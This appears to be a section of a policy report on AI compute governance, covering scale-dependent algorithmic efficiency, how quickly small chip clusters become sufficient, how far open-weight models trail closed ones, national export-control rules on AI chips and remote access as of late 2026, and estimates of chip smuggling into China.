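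They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a summary of what came before, while a Transformer can compare each word directly with earlier ones. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, the Transformer would need 352 times less.

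The other method whose value grew with scale was a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers' 2020 advice relied on small models and favoured model size too much. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. The remaining methods together cut it by a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the Transformer's reduction gives roughly 3,400, which is still short of 22,000 but much closer. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total.

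Sanderson and colleagues (2025) also separate advances that depend on compute from those that don't. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the results, components such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, gave gains of about 1.7 times. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 50 times for training runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

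If this pattern is general, it makes controls on large clusters more useful. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 8 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP it saves

8 × 2⁶ = 512.

A group limited to small training runs gains only a factor of 8 from a paper that everyone can read. Controls would leave that group with fewer chips and less benefit from each published idea. The group might also overlook good ideas, since a method that greatly improves large models can show little benefit on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion.

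The Transformer helps to reconcile the two studies. It accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it needed less computing to develop than most methods on Barnett's list. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, and it beat the LSTM even at small scale. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of a discovery that needs large experiments, because researchers who relied on small models got the answer wrong. On this evidence, a research ban in a few countries wouldn't stop people elsewhere from discovering another advance like the Transformer, but a shortage of chips could stop them from getting most of its value.

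That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for their scaling comparison had 29 million parameters (weights), while the biggest open-weight models now have trillions. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the factor of 352 considerably, and hardly anyone has worked out how best to train large LSTMs. The conclusion also depends on two scale-dependent advances, and the study only covers the period up to 2023.

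### How long before 16 chips are enough

A cluster of 16 H100s is small enough to escape some of the limits on compute that people have proposed. At 40% of peak speed, it performs

16 × 1.26 × 10²² ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP per year.

A result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today is therefore 500 times too large for a year's work on this cluster. If better methods divide the requirement by *g* every year, the result comes within a year's work after

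log(500) / log(*g*) years.

Writers on AI policy often say that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, which rounds up the estimate of 2.83 by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1 for the same period. A figure for 2026 comes from one developer and covers one pair of models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about a year after Kimi K2, and it credits two changes to the model's design with making K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

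| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the figure | Wait for the 16-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, up to 2023 | 8.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | Moonshot, Kimi K3 against Kimi K2 | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | An assumption, for much faster research | 2.7 years |

These waits assume that new methods cut the computing requirement by the same factor on 16 chips as they do for the largest developers, which is doubtful because the savings depend on scale. As the requirement falls, each new method has to work on a smaller training run. If the yearly reduction fell gradually from a factor of 3 at 10²⁶ FLOP to a factor of 2 at the cluster's scale, the wait would be about seven years instead of 5.7.

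The past rate of efficiency gains may also be the wrong one to project forward. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers, each with the same extra improvement that doubles its efficiency. The series gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but it is always just twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Part of the measured progress up to 2023 therefore came from developers building larger models with a design from 2017. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods already includes that gain, so the 16-chip cluster can't benefit from it again.

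The wait could also be much shorter. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from one design change, and another such change could cut the computing requirement by a large factor within a year or two. The owner of 16 chips could then use a design that others had discovered and published.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, gives more recent data on the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. In natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the probability the models gave to the correct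 next piece of text rose from about 37% to 47% (as a geometric average).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they fitted two straight lines to these data. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

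The post doesn't show that the compute needed for a given result is now also falling seven times faster, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it finds better methods, and the post doesn't give the compute behind each model. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and its unused compute all at once. If so, part of the recent fast decline in loss made up for the earlier delay. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in the second half of 2026, the loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year.

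Loss also doesn't reflect what developers do after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training.

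Neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues studied these later stages, so they say little about the methods behind much of the progress from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues do cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of that size would shorten the 5.7-year wait by 2.1 years, although reasoning models cost more to run.

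### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how quickly other developers catch up. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a public closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, had scored as high on a common index, and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

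Other estimates vary, partly because they use different tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives an undated average of three months.

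A single average can hide large differences between tasks. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, suspects that the index from Artificial Analysis, the company whose data Raschka also used, makes open models look closer to the leaders than they are. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking in a British test, and that it was also weak at mathematics. A government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the hacking result than the average. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the real lag is probably longer.

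Raschka measures the gap between open and closed models, which isn't quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. The open model from Amazon, an American company, trails Moonshot's by about three months. Chinese companies may also have better models that they have not released.

Moonshot's three-month lag is not good evidence for the one-discovery model, in which ideas spread quickly and anyone can use them, because Moonshot is not a developer with few chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to train on a small cluster in a reasonable time. If methods improve threefold a year, 93 days of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3, so a follower who relied on that alone would need about three quarters of the leader's compute. Moonshot therefore either had a great deal of compute, had better methods of its own, or learned from the leaders in some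 way that saved compute.

### How methods and abilities spread

Published papers are the easiest of these channels to observe. Barnett found 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. That probably overstates DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. Methods also spread out of China. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, it also published a technical report, fast code for part of the model's calculations, and tools for running AI agents at scale, all of which American companies can use.

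Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. How much this contributes is hard to estimate, because companies have no reason to announce which ideas new employees brought. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and someone could explain many of them to a new colleague in an afternoon. Together, a few such changes would be worth more than three months of general progress.

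Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. This saves compute and research because the leader has already worked out how to produce good answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of China's recent progress, which several leading Chinese companies deny. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly used outputs from Anthropic's Claude, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 was also the largest open-weight model yet, and thezvi thinks its size explains many of its gains.

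The leading companies have more control over distillation than over published papers. They can refuse suspicious customers, hide a model's reasoning, or not release the model at all. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that these defences, together with tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, might widen the Chinese lag to nine months. If the lag does widen, it will be hard to tell which change caused it, because both took effect at about the same time.

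Distillation is also limited because it depends on somebody else having built a stronger model first. It can keep a follower within a few months of the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. If an agreement slowed the leaders, followers that depended on distillation would slow down too, while those with their own methods and enough chips could carry on.

### When AI does the research

So far, research has needed people to think of methods and chips to test them. AI that does research replaces some of the people with more chips. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters for controls. Suppose the speed of research is

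√(*L* × *K*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *K* the number of chips they use for experiments. If a country loses half its chips but keeps its researchers, research slows by 29%.

Now suppose that AI does all the work of the researchers, and that each chip can run the equivalent of *r* of them. A country with *N* chips uses *x* of them to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments, so the speed is

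√(*r* × *x* × (*N* − *x*)).

This is highest when the country divides its chips equally, which gives a speed of *N*√*r* / 2. The number of people no longer appears in the formula, so restrictions on human researchers have less effect than before, and a country with many chips but few AI scientists could become a serious competitor. Chip controls have more effect, because losing half the chips now halves the speed of research.

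Better AI raises *r*, though. If each chip can do the work of four times as many researchers, research goes twice as fast on the same hardware. A limit on chips would then have to tighten over time to have the same effect, and it would matter more who has the weights of the most capable models.

Small clusters can't yet run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, but 16 H100s with the standard 80 gigabytes of memory per chip hold only 1.28 terabytes in total. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla describes a setup with at least 64 chips for running the model, although eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips are enough for a minimal version. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about ten points below the leader in Mozilla's comparison. A hidden group with 16 older chips would therefore have to use a weaker AI researcher, and would have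 to stop its experiments whenever the AI needed the chips.

How much AI already speeds up research is in dispute. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If efficiency research also doubled in speed, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the 16-chip cluster would be enough after 2.8 years instead of 5.7. However, METR measured improvement in the models' abilities, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic used.

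The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. That acceleration came with reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change a year later. This is plausible because the two jumps are similar in size. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily decide between the explanations.

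OpenAI's post describes the sudden run of mathematical results from AI and suggests that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Mathematics is an imperfect guide, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while testing a new training method requires training a model. OpenAI acknowledges this difference but points out that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. A few dozen chips may be enough to make important discoveries if AI can find such ideas by reasoning and confirm them on small models. But if the best ideas show their value only in large training runs, AI systems doing research will have to wait for the same scarce clusters as human researchers.

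## How national rules on AI technology differ

Governments restrict advanced chips, and the machines that make them, much more than they restrict ideas for using the chips. The table compares American law with examples from elsewhere as of December 2026.

| | United States | Examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence for China and many other countries, even for chips made abroad with American technology | The EU lists data-centre chips; Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips onward |
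| Chipmaking equipment | Licence for China, including for some foreign-made machines | The Netherlands and Japan license exports of their own machines |
| Rented compute | Licence for foreign data centres that provide large amounts to Chinese companies | The EU has no equivalent |
| Model weights | No AI-specific control since November 2026 | The EU has safety duties for large models but no export licence written for them |
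| Unpublished know-how | Licence if the control list restricts it; training methods have no entry of their own | China restricts exports of some algorithms and the travel of some researchers |
| Published research | Exempt | Exempt in the EU |

### Research, know-how and weights in American law

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls. It exempts published information, meaning anything the owner has made public without limiting who may pass it on, such as a journal article, a talk at an open conference or code on a public website. Results that researchers intend to publish are exempt only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Researchers needed no licence to publish the Transformer, and they would not need one to publish an equally valuable method today.

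A company that keeps a method secret loses this exemption, and the deemed-export rule then applies when it shares the method with its own foreign staff. An employee's country under the rule is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. The company needs a licence only if the control list restricts that technology for that country, and the list has no specific entry for methods of training language models. An American AI company can therefore generally teach a training method to a Chinese employee without a licence, so company secrecy does more than export law to keep such methods from spreading.

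American law restricts how people can use some skills. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they bring no documents or equipment.

BIS also wrote a control for AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a January 2025 requirement for a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which did not cover open-weight models. The government never enforced the requirement and removed it in November 2026. General rules on sanctions and weapons programmes still apply to weights, but a company copying its best model to a data centre in Europe no longer faces an AI-specific licence requirement.

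### Chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The United States introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They applied to chips that both computed and exchanged data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia made versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new test included performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its area. The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through a third country.

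Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS extended its rules to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip and told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. Machines from Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because those countries had similar controls.

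The January 2025 rule that introduced the control on weights, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, except for buyers in 18 allied countries. Most other buyers could have expected approval up to a national cap, and those in the most sensitive countries a refusal. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

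In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for better chips.

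The rules on sending AI chips to Malaysia have changed a lot since 2023, when companies could do so without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have imposed a national cap, and companies have needed a licence since November 2026.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the latest rule. It uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean artificial intelligence in general, not AI beyond human ability, because a presidential order has replaced the older term in US government documents.

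Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had three ways around the controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). They could have chips diverted through another country, design their own and have a foreign factory make them, or rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. The November rule addresses all three.

To reduce diversion, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for servers that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

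The rule makes it harder for a foreign factory to treat chips designed in China as too weak to need a licence. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and the rule removes some of the ways a factory could rebut that presumption.

The control on renting is the largest change. An exporter needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States.

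It also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a transfer, and its operator needs a licence. Operators that already provided this much compute have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

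Exporters must collect a data centre's records of its checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. A start-up in Paris with a large cluster in Spain could therefore bring the cluster under the rule by selling its models to a company in Shanghai.

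### How much computing the threshold allows

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed the threshold. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system are also enough.

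For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40% use, a year's work is

0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or roughly 10²⁵. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on a cluster of this size, so a Chinese company can't rent enough chips for the largest runs from one foreign data centre without a licence. But the limit leaves plenty of room for research. Of the 36 training methods that Barnett studied, about half needed no more than eight H100s, which is around 1% of the threshold.

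Lawyers disagree about whether an operator must add up what several Chinese customers use when applying the threshold. The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones, but the wording leaves this question open. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the threshold as a limit for each end customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at the site, which suggests one total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the question unresolved.

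Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. Together they use 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each uses only about 1.6 million. The rule's explanatory text refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to their combined total. A cautious operator would use the combined total.

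Neither reading limits what one customer can rent worldwide. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at every one, while having 3,500 chips in total, enough for many separate experiments. Combining them for one training run would be harder, because slow connections between the sites would limit the chips' performance, and connecting the sites so that they worked as one could make them "linked data centres" under the rule.

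BIS also says that an older control applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, however small the data centre is. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is under the new threshold, but the older control applies because the company is using 60% of the capacity. BIS says the older control has applied in this way since 2023, and it asks companies that broke it to report themselves.

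A court may reject that claim. BIS once advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to let it regulate remote access, apparently because it thought the existing law was insufficient. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Recommender systems and American data centres

BIS exempts compute that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A system that can generate text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone who relies on the exemption must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of compute and the checks they made.

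Applying the exemption requires someone to distinguish between two uses of the same chips. A server can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the company that sold it does not see either use. BIS depends on what the data centre reports. Katten also points to a contradiction with another passage, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

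No matching limit applies to data centres inside the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review notes that a chip installed in an American data centre has not left the country. The rule therefore doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Texas, while one that rents 1,000 in Malaysia needs its supplier to have a licence. One reason for the difference may be that the American government can investigate a company in Texas much more easily. But other governments can't treat the rule as a general limit on dangerous training runs, because it restricts particular customers abroad and doesn't limit what American developers train at home.

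### The Netherlands, Japan and the EU

The Dutch government has never let ASML send China its most advanced machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Since September 2023 it has also required export licences for some of ASML's older models. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. The Japanese rule doesn't name China, but exports to China need individual licences, while exports to 42 friendlier destinations have a simpler procedure.

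The United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated their export rules on chipmaking equipment without a treaty. Mondaq's *Higher Fences* describes the American rules of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese ones. Such coordination is possible because very few countries make the most advanced machines. It would be much harder for something that dozens of countries could produce.

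EU countries share one list of dual-use goods, but national authorities issue the licences, and each country can also keep its own list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other EU members may then require licences for the same items, though they don't have to. So two companies in neighbouring EU countries can face different rules for the same machine.

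The common list has recently become closer to American controls. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the version in force since 20 November 2026. That version covers any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000, which includes the H100, and weaker data-centre chips that meet a performance density threshold of 5.92, which the American rules also use. The update added equipment for inspecting and making the masks used to print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

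Unlike the American controls, the EU list applies to all destinations outside the EU. A standing authorisation covers most exports to countries such as the United States, Britain and Japan. It doesn't cover China, so an exporter needs an individual licence to sell there. The EU has no equivalent of the American control on rented compute.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the authorities and assess the model's risks before offering it in the EU. This limit equals a year's computing at the American threshold, but the consequences of exceeding it are different. A developer that meets the EU's duties may train and sell the model, and the Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research.

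### Singapore and Malaysia

Countries that host data centres have less reason to restrict them. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. China and the United States are both among Malaysia's largest foreign investors.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through its territory. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over alleged chip diversion, along with six related companies. Malaysia's investment agency then told data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister also promised to make data centres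 disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These disclosures would resemble the inventory of nuclear material that a government gives the IAEA, but no international inspector would check them.

Singapore enforces internationally agreed export lists, but its government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. It can still act if someone also breaks Singaporean law. In 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Fraud law would not help against a buyer who openly sent chips to China.

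American pressure probably explains part of this cooperation, since BIS can cut off a country's chip supply. That gives the United States some enforcement power inside countries that have not adopted its rules, as long as American companies keep making chips that the rest of the world can't easily replace.

### China's controls

China also applies its export law abroad. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) describes a July decision that barred Chinese exporters from selling dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, and barred foreigners from passing on such goods if they came from China. The Chinese government said it was responding to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

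China keeps a separate list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In 2020, shortly after the United States demanded the sale of TikTok's American business, China added algorithms that use people's data to recommend content to them. China therefore restricts a technology that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers harmless enough to exempt.

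China also restricts foreign travel by AI workers, which most other countries don't do. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since earlier in the year. The government now requires the spouses and children of some executives to get approval as well, even for short trips. Since 15 September 2026, it has been able to ban people from leaving if it considers them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

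These limits could slow the spread of tacit knowledge and unpublished methods, which export licences control poorly. But the Business Times notes that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. The limits also don't cover published work, so a foreign developer can still learn a great deal from DeepSeek's papers and weights.

### Why the shared lists fall behind

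Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use goods because the group decides by consensus. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not among its roughly 40 members. The group is therefore poorly suited to controls on advanced chips, which are aimed partly at Russia and depend heavily on Taiwan.

Russia's veto became a legal problem for the EU because the European Commission may add items to the EU list only if member states have accepted an international commitment to control them. In May 2025, EU governments adopted a workaround that the Commission had proposed in a 2024 policy paper. They promised one another to control certain extra items without waiting for consensus. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes these promises as commitments they made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even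 though the group as a whole had not agreed. The Commission used these commitments to add entries on quantum computers and powerful chips in 2025, and added more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2026 after a second round of promises.

The international groups can still agree on less contentious items. The 2026 EU update also carried over their decisions to relax controls on industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries. The groups have difficulty agreeing on new technology that some members want to keep from others.

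National rules would still differ widely even if the Wassenaar list were up to date, because each member makes its own licensing decisions and none has to limit what its companies do at home. The list also exempts published information and basic scientific research, much as American law does.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 soon after Khan's network came to light, gives all UN members some duties in common. They must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws against such groups making or acquiring these weapons, secure and account for related materials, and control their export and transit.

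The resolution does not mention AI or computing. Its definition of related materials includes equipment and technology that could help someone design such weapons, if they appear in a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list. Once a country has listed AI models that can design a pathogen, a government could argue that the definition covers them. But the resolution doesn't require any country to list them, and it would not cover an AI that was dangerous for another reason, such as an ability to attack computer networks.

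The resolution also lets each government decide what controls are appropriate. A committee collects reports and helps countries that ask for assistance, but it has no inspectors. A country can comply on paper by passing an export law that nobody enforces.

### Common obligations and supplier rules

Nuclear safeguards use the same significant quantities in every country, and a government that has accepted inspections by treaty can't change its obligations alone. By contrast, a Malaysian data centre's duties to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) come from American law, which the American government can change at any time. It has reversed its policy on chips for Malaysia twice since January 2025.

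AI controls resemble the export lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they have no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to support them. A few countries decide what to sell and to whom, while the buyers have made no general promise about how they will use what they buy. The buyers also get nothing like the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology. A company in Jakarta that wants advanced chips can only apply for a licence, and officials in Washington will weigh the application against American security and foreign policy.

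## Evidence on smuggled, rented and licensed AI chips

Chinese companies get American-designed AI chips from abroad in three main ways. Smugglers bring chips into China without a licence, data centres in other countries rent out chips that never enter China, and the US government licenses some sales. The available figures on smuggling count chips, while those on renting measure access and those on licences count permissions.

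### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the total, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines estimates of chips leaving legal supply chains and chips on sale inside China.

To estimate how many chips leave legal supply chains, Epoch AI listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in indictments and news reports. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. One concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker (141,000), and the other concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026 (111,000). Epoch AI then adjusted the total down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached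 China, and up, to allow for undetected smuggling.

A rough version of the calculation shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, which makes 191,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If journalists and investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is

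153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

If they discover 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if they discover 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone can account for almost the whole range. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

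To estimate the number of chips on sale in China, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. They assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two estimates overlap, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because they share some cases. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the range because a high draw from one is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the published range understates the uncertainty.

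*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 but doesn't name its source. It is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 when it counts chips instead of H100-equivalents, and the newsletter ChinaTalk has estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. CSET's number is probably one of these, not separate confirmation. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both drew on the same work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers.

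That 2024 estimate drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered the sellers' figures patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS (2023) had expected smugglers to manage thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. All the later estimates have medians well above that.

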